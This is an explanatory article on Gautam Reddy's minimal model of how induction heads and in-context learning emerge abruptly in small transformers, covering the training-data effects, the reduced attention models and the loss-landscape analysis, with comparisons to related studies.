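# Gautam Reddy's minimal model of the abrupt emergence of induction heads in in-context learning

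## The question, the task and the network

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to answer a new query from examples in its input, with no change to the network's weights. For example, when an unfamiliar surname appears in a story, a language model can complete the name correctly the next time it comes up. This ability often appears suddenly, after a long stretch of training in which the network makes little use of the examples.

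In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, the physicist Gautam Reddy (2024) set out to explain why in-context learning emerges abruptly. He trained a very small network on an artificial labelling task. The setup was simple enough that he could replace the network's attention layers with two or three numbers and still reproduce its behaviour. He proposes that the ability emerges when the network forms an induction head, a two-layer attention circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies what followed it. The circuit and the classifier after it make up three nested nonlinear steps, which the network learns in sequence. The classifier improves slowly until the network reaches the start of a steep drop in error, and then the network learns the remaining steps quickly.

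A network can also solve the task without using the examples in its input. Each kind of item keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can store the item-label pairs in its weights. This is in-weights learning, the ordinary way a classifier learns. Reddy therefore had to explain both why the in-context solution appears abruptly and why some training data lead to it while other data lead to memorisation.

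### Training, loss and attention

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and improves them by gradient descent. For each training example, the network computes a probability for every possible answer, and a loss function turns these into one number that measures the error. Reddy used cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. With 32 possible labels, the loss is log 32, about 3.47, if the network gives every label the same probability, and about 0.01 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99.

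The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Each step is proportional in size to the slope, so the weights hardly move where the loss is nearly flat and move fast where it is steep. Training that crosses a flat region and then reaches a steep one should therefore produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden fall.

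Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, read their input as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. An attention layer moves information between the tokens. To decide how much token i should receive from token j, the layer multiplies the vector of i by a matrix Q and the vector of j by a matrix K, and takes the dot product of the two results as a score. The softmax function then converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to one:

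pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Token i receives the sum of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by these numbers and multiplied by a third matrix, V. One set of the three matrices makes up an attention head. One token "attends to" another when the corresponding weight is large. Softmax is strongly nonlinear. Three tokens with equal scores each get a third of the attention, but if one score rises by 3, that token's share jumps to 91 percent.

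### Induction heads in language models

The first of the two findings that Reddy combined came from the AI company Anthropic. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformers throughout their training. They counted an attention head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raised the predicted probability of the attended token.

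These heads formed in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using a long context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which is a broader measure than answering a query from examples. The difference rose from below 0.15 before the window to about 0.4 after it and stayed there for the rest of training. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Models with a single layer showed none of these changes.

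In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models were better after the window at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence that induction heads explain the improvement is causal in small models but only correlational in large ones. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models at test time, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They also modified the architecture so that each head could mix information from the previous token into the current token's key, which makes an induction head possible within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. For large models, they had only about 15 snapshots per training run. They also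 suggested that the window might be the point at which a model first learns to combine its layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form at the same time. However much the heads contribute, their timing does not explain why they form so abruptly.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the abruptness matters for AI safety because undesired or dangerous behaviour could emerge in the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that if a little more training can add an ability, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list predicting when abilities will appear among the aims of research on the internal workings of networks, citing both the induction-head findings and Reddy's work.

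### The four operations of an induction head

Suppose the input consists of two items with their labels, followed by an item that needs a label:

sparrow, RED, trout, BLUE, sparrow, ?

The last "sparrow" is the query. (Researchers also call the products of the matrix Q queries, but that is a separate meaning.) Reddy divides the work of an induction head into four operations.

1. In the first attention layer, the label RED attends to the token immediately before it, the first "sparrow". It does so by position alone. BLUE attends to "trout" in the same way.
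2. The first layer's V matrix writes the content of "sparrow" into the vector of RED. The copy goes into a "buffer", a part of the vector space at right angles to the part that holds RED's own content, so RED now carries both pieces of information without mixing them up.
3. In the second attention layer, the query compares its own content with the buffers of the earlier tokens. RED's buffer contains "sparrow" and gets a high score, while BLUE's contains "trout" and gets a low one. The query therefore attends to RED.
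4. The second layer's V matrix writes the content of RED into the vector of the query. The classifier reads this vector and outputs RED.

The third operation needs the result of the second, so a standard attention network requires at least two layers. None of the four operations depends on what a sparrow is or which label goes with it, so the same circuit can label an item that never occurred in training, as long as the context contains a matching example.

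### The experiment that Reddy simplified

The other finding concerned training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models learn in context when nobody explicitly trains them to. They suspected that the statistics of language were the cause, and tested this on images, where they could control the statistics.

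Their images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image. A 12-layer transformer had to predict the query's label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising the characters' labels or, where the query's character appeared in the context, by reading the label there.

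Chan and colleagues mixed two types of sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times in the context. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network could not succeed by giving the most frequent label. In the other sequences, they drew the images at random from the whole collection. They tested in-context learning with characters the network had never seen, assigning the labels anew in each sequence. They tested in-weights learning with familiar characters, but left the query's character out of the context.

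The composition of the data determined which kind of learning appeared. The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even with the same number of layers and parameters as the transformer. But a 12-layer transformer with a separate network for processing images is hard to analyze, so Reddy kept the structure of the experiment and simplified everything else.

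### Reddy's task

In Reddy's version the input is a sequence of N items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. The network has to assign the query to one of L labels. The items are random vectors in place of images. There are K classes, each with a central vector μ, and an item of class k has the content

x = (μₖ + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

Here η is random noise drawn separately for each item, and ε sets how much items of the same class differ. The components of μ and η come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions, so both vectors have a length of about one. Dividing by √(1 + ε²) keeps the item's length at about one for any ε.

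By default, Reddy used L = 32 labels, N = 8 pairs, D = 63 dimensions and ε = 0.1. With these values, two items of the same class are nearly identical (their dot product is about 0.99), while the dot product of two items from different classes is typically within about 0.13 of zero, so an induction head can easily detect a match. Memorising is harder because there are usually many more classes than labels. With 1,024 classes, 32 share each label on average, and since the central vectors are random, classes that share a label have nothing else in common.

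Each token's vector also has 65 position dimensions, all zero except the one that marks the token's place. Each 17-token sequence starts at a random place among these positions. The random start favours a rule like "attend to the previous token" over one tied to particular positions.

At least one item in the context belongs to the query's class, and every label in the context appears equally often, so counting labels does not help. As in the Omniglot experiment, each class keeps the same label, and a network can reach zero loss by either route. Reddy could shift the balance between the two by changing K, ε, the burstiness B (how many times each class present in a context occurs there) and the Zipf exponent a (how steeply class frequency falls with rank).

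### The network and the tests

The network has two attention layers with one head each. If uᵢ is the input vector at position i, the first layer computes

vᵢ = uᵢ + V₁ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ uⱼ

where the sum runs over position i and all positions before it, and the pᵢⱼ are the softmax weights. The layer adds what it gathers to the original vector and so preserves the token's own content. The second layer does the same to the vectors vᵢ, with its own matrices. Only the final vector at the query's position goes on to the classifier, which has three layers of 128 units and ends in a softmax over the L labels.

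The classifier is deeper than in-context learning requires because Reddy found that perfect memorisation needed at least three layers over the range of settings he studied. If a network with a weaker classifier had learned to use the context, its inability to memorise could have been the reason. He trained with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 sequences. He repeated every experiment with six random seeds, each with new initial weights and new data.

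Since both solutions give the correct answer during training, the loss alone cannot tell them apart. Reddy used three tests that do.

To measure in-weights learning, Reddy drew the classes of the query and of the context items independently. With 1,024 equally common classes and eight items, the query's class appears in the context less than 1 percent of the time, so a correct answer almost always has to come from the weights.

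Reddy's main test of in-context learning used novel classes. He drew new central vectors, gave each new class one of the existing labels at random, and put B examples of the query's class in the context. The weights hold no information about these classes. Random guessing among the 32 labels would be right about 3 percent of the time. A network that had only learned to pick one of the labels in the context would be right 12.5 percent of the time when the context has eight different labels. Reddy's score counts these correct guesses, so a modest rise in it does not show that the network has formed an induction head. Chan and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing only the network's outputs for the two labels in the context, which put chance at one half.

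The remaining test used familiar classes with swapped labels. The context paired an item with a different label from the one it had in training, and the network was scored correct only if it predicted the new label. Memorisation gives the old label, so the network has to use the context to succeed. A network that has memorised the class and can also read the context may therefore pass the test with novel classes but fail this one, if the memorised label determines its output.

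## Experiments on how training data decides between context and memory

Reddy changed one property of the training data at a time to see what makes a network rely more on the context or more on memorisation. His base case had 1,024 equally common classes and a burstiness of 1.

Training on more classes made the network better at labelling novel classes from the context and worse on the in-weights test. Higher burstiness and more noise within classes had the same effects. But the classifier was strong enough to memorise the classes, since the same network did so perfectly when Reddy drew the query's class independently of the context (B = 0).

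Stephanie Chan and colleagues had found effects in the same directions with Omniglot characters and a much larger transformer. They raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. The network memorised less when there were more characters. Seeing each character less often does not fully explain this, because the network with 1,600 characters had memorised less even after the same number of exposures per character. They also increased the variation within each class, from one fixed image per character to images with random pixel noise, and finally to all 20 drawings. To their surprise, in-context learning improved even though the task was harder, because memorisation suffered more.

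The two studies define burstiness differently. Chan and colleagues varied the share of bursty sequences, whereas Reddy put a match in every context of his main runs and varied the number of copies. Reddy reports, without showing the runs, that the network always ended up memorising when he replaced some of these sequences with ones whose classes he drew at random. Only memorisation can bring the loss to zero there, because the context may not contain the right label. Chan and colleagues, however, saw strong in-context learning with a tenth of the sequences random. Training length may explain part of the difference, since they stopped at about 500,000 steps, by which point in-context learning was already declining in some of their runs.

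Reddy also mixed in sequences of novel classes with random labels, which the network could predict only from the context. Neither context nor memory alone could then bring the loss to zero, and the network learned to use both. So even this small network has enough capacity for both solutions, at least with the 256 noiseless classes in that experiment.

### Common and rare classes

In the experiments so far, all classes were equally common. In language, a few words are very frequent and most are rare. A Zipf distribution describes this pattern, with the frequency of the class at rank k proportional to 1/kᵃ. With 1,024 classes and a = 1, the ten most common classes make up 39 percent of the data and the rarer half of the classes about 9 percent. With a = 2, the top ten make up 94 percent and the rarer half less than 0.1 percent.

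In both studies, networks trained with an exponent near 1 learned to use the context and also memorised the common classes, but not the rare ones. In the Omniglot experiment, accuracy on characters outside the ten most common stayed at chance for every exponent. Chan and colleagues noted that natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though they expected the best value to depend on the training setup.

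Reddy's in-weights test is less strict when the data are skewed. He drew the test items from the same skewed distribution, so at a = 1 the query's class appears in the context by chance in about one sequence in six. Some of the measured "memorisation" could therefore be copying, which the test used by Chan and colleagues rules out.

### Learning at different rates

In Reddy's explanation, the network learns to use the context and to memorise labels independently and at different rates. Whichever removes the loss first stops the other, because gradient descent changes the weights only in response to error. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. This size falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a network that already answers correctly from the context has almost no gradient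 left for memorising labels, and vice versa.

More classes and more noise slow memorisation, so in-context learning has more time to form. More copies of the query's class in the context speed up in-context learning by giving the network more examples to use. The loss on queries with no match in the context remains until the network memorises their classes. Memorisation cannot remove the loss on novel classes, so training on a mixture of these two kinds of query forces the network to learn both memorisation and in-context learning.

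The Zipf result follows from applying the same reasoning class by class. Common classes appear so often that the network memorises them early. The rare classes still produce errors, and together they are frequent enough to drive in-context learning. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is near zero for all classes, so memorisation stops before it reaches the rare ones. If a is well above 1, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss to drive in-context learning. If a is below 1, the outcome depends on whether there are enough classes to make memorisation slow.

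Reddy called this only "one potential explanation". It fits his results, but he did not measure the two rates separately. A simpler possible explanation for why more classes favour the context is that the network lacks the capacity to memorise them all.

### A quantitative test

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) simplified the task further to decide between these explanations. Each token contains an item and its label, there are only two labels (+1 and −1), and the query is an exact copy of one of the N context items. K is now the number of distinct items. Because each token already joins an item to its label, the network does not need a first layer to do so. It uses a single attention layer followed by a three-layer classifier.

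With N = 100, the outcome changed sharply at a threshold K* of about 10,000 items. The network memorised when the number of items was well below K* and used the context when it was well above.

To explain the threshold, they built a model in which the two abilities simply add up. The score for the label +1 is

score = φ(x) + w Σⱼ pⱼ ℓⱼ, with pⱼ proportional to exp(β xⱼ·x)

Here x is the query, and xⱼ and ℓⱼ are the items and labels in the context. The memorising part φ is a classifier that receives only the query. In the attention part, β sets how strongly attention favours a matching item and w sets how much the label found there counts. In-context learning requires both to be large. Early in training they grow according to

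dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

The number c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part assigns to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls towards zero as memorisation proceeds. The number c₂, between 0 and 1, also depends only on the memorising part. Both w and β grow slowly at first because of the factor 1/N, but each grows faster as the other gets larger, so the growth ends in a sudden jump. Memorisation slows the growth of both by reducing c₁, while the attention part has almost no effect on memorisation until the jump.

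The outcome therefore depends on how much learning the attention part can do before c₁ vanishes. Nguyen and Reddy measure this with 2∫c₁ dt, which works like a clock that runs at normal speed while nothing is memorised and slows to a halt as memorisation finishes. The reading at which it halts is the memorisation time. In-context learning wins if the time it needs, t_ICL, is shorter than that. For a small starting value β₀ and w starting at zero, this time is

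t_ICL ≈ √(2π) N e^(−β₀)

up to a constant that converts it into training steps.

They had no theory for the memorisation time, so they measured it by training the classifier alone on K items, with K between 500 and 50,000. The time grew as about K^0.7. At the threshold K*, memorisation and in-context learning take equally long, so K*^0.7 must be proportional to the context length N, and K* should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. They then trained the original one-layer transformer, not the simplified model, with different context lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the number of items needed for in-context learning by about 2.7.

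Other predictions also held. When every training step used new items, which made memorisation impossible, the median time to in-context learning grew in proportion to N, as it also did in a two-layer transformer. Of about 250 runs near the threshold with different random seeds, some learned to use the context fairly early and the others never did within about 450,000 steps. In the theory, intermediate times are rare because small differences in β₀ have an exponential effect on t_ICL, and progress towards in-context learning almost stops later in training.

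These results count against limited memory as the cause in this model. Trained alone, the classifier could memorise up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, so it still had spare capacity at the threshold. Limited memory is even less able to explain why the threshold depends on context length. The memorising part never receives the context, so its capacity should be the same whether the context has 50 items or 200, yet the threshold moved by nearly the predicted amount.

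The theory does allow limited memory to matter in some cases. If a network can never finish memorising, c₁ stays above zero and in-context learning always emerges eventually. Rare classes in Zipf data can have the same effect even when the network has enough capacity. Nguyen and Reddy postulated the additive model rather than deriving it from the transformer, and they measured the exponent 0.7 for one kind of classifier. They assumed random label counts in each context; exactly equal counts make in-context learning much less reliable. Because their task needs only one attention layer, the test supports the competition between two rates but provides little evidence about the two-layer induction head. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) instead explains the threshold as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is.

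### When in-context learning fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that networks that learn to use the context often stop doing so with further training. A network should keep using the context if learning to do so stops it from memorising. They repeated the Omniglot experiment with a match in every context, but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times longer than before. In-context accuracy rose and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall and memorisation slowly improved. More classes or a moderate Zipf skew postponed the decline, and deeper networks did not prevent it.

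Reddy's network showed no such fading. He suggested that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set even after they have learned to use the context. Nguyen and Reddy later turned this into a calculation. Once in-context learning has formed, the loss in their model is approximately

loss ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the classifier memorises. The second term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, with strength λ. In-context learning makes the first term small, which slows memorisation greatly but does not stop it. Meanwhile the penalty pulls w down. The two forces balance when we^w = c₃/λ. With λ = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, but only 0.57 once c₃ has fallen to 0.001. By then the attention part has little influence. Without weight decay, w would go on growing and in-context learning would persist. In their transformer, fading appeared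 when they applied heavier weight decay to the attention layer than to the classifier.

This agrees with some of what Singh and colleagues saw. In their networks, weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent fading, but weight decay on the layers thought to store memorised information reduced it. However, their networks also lost in-context learning without any weight decay, which the theory does not explain. Nguyen and Reddy point out that weight decay is hard to trace through the parts of a large network, but this cannot explain why fading occurs without it.

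Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades because softmax never gives the matching example all of the attention, so copying leaves a small error that memorisation can remove. A later experiment by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, supports the broader idea that imperfect matching is the cause. When the context contained exactly the same image as the query, not just another drawing of the same character, in-context learning persisted in both a two-layer and a 12-layer network. This may also be why it persisted for Reddy, whose items within a class were nearly identical by default, but the studies differ in other ways, including the training algorithm, so the comparison is not conclusive. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that a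 network never goes on to memorise when the diversity of its training data is above a critical level.

### Are the two abilities really independent?

Singh and colleagues' 2025 study also challenges the assumption that the two abilities develop separately. They trained a two-layer network, without a classifier of the kind Reddy used, on 12,800 classes and contexts of two pairs. After in-context learning had faded, the network did well only if the correct label appeared in the context, though the label could be next to the wrong item. The network had memorised which label belongs to the query, but used that association to find the label in the context and copy it. They call this "context-constrained in-weights learning".

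This strategy and in-context learning shared the second attention layer. As the network switched from in-context learning to this strategy, the second layer stayed nearly the same, while heads in the first layer went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own. To test whether the sharing mattered, Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve. It got stuck on a long plateau, but learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. The slow strategy can therefore help in-context learning to form before replacing it.

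They agree with Reddy that timing matters, since networks that had fully learned the context-constrained strategy did not acquire in-context learning afterwards, even on data that favoured it. They disagree with him about independence, and the different architectures may partly explain why. Reddy's network has a separate classifier that can store labels, whereas theirs has to store almost everything in its attention layers. Reddy's in-weights test also leaves the correct label out of most contexts, so the perfect memorisation he found cannot have been context-constrained.

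*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also treats the two abilities as separate, but replaces the race between them with a choice made for each input. In its theory, a gate selects whichever of two predictors has the lower expected error. The memorising predictor improves with every example of a class, while the in-context predictor has a minimum error that depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains. Rare or noisy classes therefore favour in-context prediction, as in Reddy's account. But in-context learning fades once memorisation becomes more accurate, even if it succeeded early in training.

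Their experiments only partly support this. In-context learning faded on artificial data with little noise and persisted with more noise. When both strategies could solve the task perfectly, it persisted on artificial data for millions of steps but weakened on Omniglot, and the theory does not predict which will happen. In another Omniglot experiment, with strong noise, the transformer lost in-context learning. A choice based on error alone would have kept it, because a network trained only to memorise never achieved a lower error than one trained to use the context.

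Bryan Chan and colleagues also tested Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight pairs of a person and a city, then began each question with a sentence that placed the person in an invented city. The original model answered with the invented city all eight times. After the extra training, the model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and produced a garbled name twice. When the sentence named a well-known city such as Toronto, it nearly always followed the context. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that new memories can override the context for particular questions, a much narrower effect than the general loss of in-context learning in the small networks.

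## Reduced models of the sudden change

When Reddy's network learns in context, its accuracy on novel classes first rises slowly from 1/L, the accuracy of guessing at random among all 32 labels, towards 1/N, the accuracy of guessing at random among the eight labels in the context. It then jumps to nearly 100 percent. Competition with memorisation can explain whether this jump happens, but not why a slow rise comes before it.

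To study the shape of the jump, Reddy mixed in many sequences of novel classes with random labels (80 percent of the data in his main example), which make the network converge quickly to the in-context solution. Before the jump, the first attention layer spread its attention evenly over the available tokens, and the query's attention in the second layer had no clear pattern. After the jump, each token attended to the one before it, and the query attended to the correct label.

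### Four progress measures

Reddy suspected that the network already used the context during the slow phase, but only to see which labels were in it. He tracked four quantities during training, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences:

- **Context-label accuracy** is the probability that the network answers with any label from the context, right or wrong.
- **Attention to labels** is the total attention that the query pays to the N labels in the second layer.
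- **Attention to the previous token** is the attention that a token pays to the one before it in the first layer.
- **Attention to the correct label** is the attention that the query pays to that label in the second layer.

Context-label accuracy and attention to labels rose during the slow phase. Attention to the previous token and to the correct label, the two signs of an induction head, appeared only at the jump. The curves were nearly the same for all six random seeds once Reddy aligned them at the point where accuracy reached 50 percent.

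The early changes might help to cause the later ones, or they might simply come first. Reddy considered three causal chains:

- **H1:** guessing among the context's labels makes the query attend to labels, and this attention leads to the induction head.
- **H2:** attention to labels leads to the induction head, whether or not guessing comes first.
- **H3:** guessing among the context's labels leads to the induction head without the help of attention to labels.

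He also allowed that the real cause might be something he had not tracked.

### The reduced attention model

To test these hypotheses, Reddy needed a network in which he could switch off one kind of attention without changing the rest. He replaced the full network's two attention layers, which contain about 98,000 weights, with three trainable numbers and kept the deep classifier.

In this reduced attention model, every token has a content vector c and a separate buffer b, which starts empty. The first layer fills the buffer of token i with a weighted sum of the contents of token i and the tokens before it. The weight on token j is

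q₁(i, j) = exp(β₁ δ(i−1, j)) / Σₖ exp(β₁ δ(i−1, k))

where δ(i−1, j) is 1 if j is the token just before i and 0 otherwise, and k runs over token i and all earlier tokens. The number β₁ therefore controls attention to the previous token. For the last of eight labels, which has 16 tokens to choose from, the previous token gets 6 percent of the attention if β₁ = 0 and 91 percent if β₁ = 5.

The second layer uses the weights

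q₂(i, j) = exp(α bⱼ·cᵢ + β₂ Δ(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(α bₖ·cᵢ + β₂ Δ(i, k))

The dot product bⱼ·cᵢ is large if the buffer of token j contains an item like token i, so α controls how strongly the query attends to a match. Δ(i, j) is 1 if i − j is odd and 0 otherwise. Items and labels alternate, so when token i is the query, Δ is 1 only for the labels, and β₂ controls attention to labels in general. The classifier receives both the query's content and what the second layer collected, so it can still memorise.

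The reduced model was trained the same way as the full network and showed very similar progress measures and the same jump. The jump came sooner, which shortened the slow phase, but the model still gradually learned to guess among the labels in the context.

Reddy then fixed β₂ at zero, so that the query could no longer favour labels in general over items. The two signs of the induction head developed as before, including the jump. This rules out H1 and H2, which both require attention to labels as an intermediate step.

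The remaining two-parameter model also reproduced all the effects of the training data found in the full network, including those of more classes and a Zipf distribution. An induction head and a classifier are therefore sufficient for both the jump and the data effects. This is weaker evidence about what the full network does, because Reddy hand-built the step that copies information into the buffer and gave the model no other way to match items. More direct evidence comes from the full network's attention patterns, which change in the same way at the same moment.

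### Removing the slow phase

H3 requires a different test, where the network gains nothing by guessing among the context's labels. Reddy set L = N = 8 with one example per class, so every context contained each of the eight labels once. Knowing which labels are present then gives no information, and chance accuracy is 1/8 from the start.

Only two of six seeds learned to use the context. The other four improved slowly and ended at a worse solution. The full network had the same problem. Across several combinations of L and N, it learned in context reliably when L was larger than N but not when they were equal.

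The conference version of Reddy's paper describes this as a test of H1, while the preprint describes it as a test of H3. H3 makes more sense, because the experiment with β₂ = 0 had already excluded H1. The result supports only a weak form of H3. Guessing among the labels makes an induction head much more likely to form, but it is not necessary, since two seeds succeeded without a slow phase.

### A formula for the loss

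To explain why the slow phase helps, Reddy wrote the loss as a function of three numbers. This landscape model keeps β₁ and α from the attention model, drops β₂, and reduces the whole classifier to a single number, ξ. This number measures how much more strongly the classifier's vector for a label responds to that label than to a different one, so at ξ = 0 the classifier cannot distinguish labels.

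The formula follows the information through the network. In the first layer, the item just before the correct label competes for that label's attention with N other tokens on average, one of which is the label itself. In the second layer, the query therefore gives the correct label the score

y = α e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + N)

and gives the other 2N tokens a score of zero. Softmax turns this into a share of attention of e^y / (e^y + 2N) for the correct label. The classifier then gives the correct label a lead of z over each of the other labels in the context, and a lead of z′ over each label that is not in the context:

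z = ξ (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξ e^y / (e^y + 2N)

The cross-entropy loss is

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

The first layer's softmax, set by β₁, affects the loss only through α, and α affects it only through ξ. If ξ is zero, even a perfect induction head does not lower the loss, because the classifier cannot use the label that the head passes to it.

### Working through an example

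With L = 32 and N = 8, training starts at ξ = α = β₁ = 0, where all labels are equally likely and the loss is ln 32, about 3.47. At this point, the derivative of the loss with respect to ξ is −(L − N) / (L(2N + 1)) = −24/544, or about −0.044. Changing α or β₁ alone leaves the loss unchanged.

In the slow phase, ξ grows and the classifier learns to favour the labels in the context, which together receive 8/17 of the query's attention even when that attention is uniform. As long as α = 0, z stays at zero, so the eight labels remain tied and the loss cannot fall below ln 8, about 2.08, however large ξ becomes.

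But a larger ξ also makes the loss slope in α. At ξ = 17 and α = β₁ = 0, the slope is about −0.10 in α and −0.03 in ξ, so attending to the right label now reduces the loss faster than improving the classifier. The slope in β₁ is still zero, because filling the buffer better has no effect when the query's attention does not depend on the buffer. It becomes nonzero as soon as α is above zero, and at α = 5 it is already −0.68.

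The following points show how steep the landscape becomes.

| ξ | α | β₁ | Attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% | 3.47 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 6% | 2.82 |
| 17 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 2.19 |
| 17 | 5 | 1 | 18% | 1.05 |
| 17 | 5 | 2 | 41% | 0.04 |

Raising ξ from 0 to 17 lowers the loss by about 0.6, while raising β₁ by 2 at the end lowers it by more than 2. This larger drop requires the correct label to get only 41 percent of the attention, because the classifier multiplies the label's lead by 17 and then applies another exponential. Reddy traces the sudden change to this "cliff" in the loss. Increasing any one of the parameters makes the loss steeper in the others, so once α and β₁ begin to grow, they speed each other up.

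Gradient descent does not pass through these exact points because it changes all three numbers at once, and α starts to grow as soon as ξ is above zero. A numerical solution from the origin reaches the cliff when ξ is only about 5 and the loss is still around 3, well before the network has learned all it can from guessing among the context's labels. The classifier is still learned first, then the second layer, then the first layer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later proved that a simplified transformer learns in this order.

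### Why equal numbers of labels cause failures

If L = N, the term for labels outside the context disappears, and with it the slope in ξ. The origin becomes a saddle point. For N = 8, the loss near it is approximately

loss ≈ ln 8 − 0.0057 ξα

The loss falls just as well when ξ and α are both negative as when both are positive. Small random differences at the start determine which way the network goes. Reddy reproduced both outcomes by starting gradient descent from two points near the origin. Even the successful run took much longer than with L > N, because the landscape around the origin is so flat.

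When ξ is negative, the query attends less to the correct label than to everything else, and the classifier picks the label that received the least attention. This can work because every label is in the context, but it works badly. If the query ignores the correct label completely, the loss at ξ = −17 is still about 1.2, while full attention to the correct label at ξ = 17 brings it to nearly zero. In Reddy's formula, the loss keeps falling slowly as ξ becomes more negative, although he describes this side as leading to a "sub-optimal minimum".

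With L > N, the slow phase prevents this failure by pushing ξ, and then α, in the positive direction.

### The same failure in other tasks

Nguyen and Reddy found a similar failure in their simpler task, where in-context learning requires both the matching strength β and the label weight w to become large. Normally, the number of +1 and −1 labels varies from context to context. The query is a copy of a random context item, so always guessing the more common label is right slightly more than half the time, or about 54 percent with 100 items. This small advantage pushes w above zero, which lets the rest of the circuit develop.

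If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, the advantage disappears. The part of the loss that depends on attention becomes approximately

−(c₁/N) w (e^β − 1)

where c₁, as before, shrinks as the network memorises. The origin is again a saddle point, with one way down where w and β are both positive and another where both are negative. Nguyen and Reddy tested this on their original transformer with about 20 seeds for each number of items. Far fewer runs learned to use the context than with random label counts, and some got stuck at intermediate solutions. A crude strategy that is only slightly better than chance can thus decide whether the network finds the good one, even when the strategy and the architecture differ from those in Reddy's first experiment.

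The crude strategy need not involve the classifier. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, which Reddy co-wrote, applies the same approach to random Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. The network first predicts each state from its overall frequency in the sequence, and later switches abruptly to an induction head. A simple averaging argument again gives a saddle point, this time in the two attention parameters, but the networks reliably moved from it toward the induction head.

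A more careful calculation found two weak regularities in the data that give the loss landscape a slope. One is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, which favors attention to the previous token. As the theory predicted, removing this regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence made that attention parameter grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Once both parameters had grown to about one, the network reached the same kind of softmax cliff.

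### What the formula leaves out

Reddy proposed the landscape model as a plausible summary of the network and did not derive it from the network's equations. It ignores the noise of stochastic gradient descent, the slight similarity between labels that comes from having a finite number of dimensions, and the item vectors that the query collects along with the labels. Its classifier never receives the query's own content and so cannot memorise, which means the formula describes how in-context learning forms but not how it competes with in-weights learning. None of the four progress measures is ξ itself, so the evidence that the classifier drives the slow phase in the full network is indirect.

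The slow phase may also depend on the architecture. Many language models use weight tying, meaning that the same vectors represent tokens in the input and score them in the output. Reddy did not use it, and remarked that it might make the slow phase unnecessary by matching the classifier to the labels from the start. In his formula, ξ would then start above zero, and α would have a slope immediately, even with L = N.

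An experiment on another task suggests that starting with a trained output layer does not always remove the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. During a long plateau, it got only the first answer right, which it could copy from the input. When they fixed the embeddings and output layer at their final trained values and retrained the rest, the plateau remained. It disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and attention weights instead, so the bottleneck was learning the right attention pattern. Their main network had a single attention layer without softmax, which shows that a plateau followed by a sudden fall in loss does not require nested attention softmaxes in every task.

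### An intrinsic curriculum

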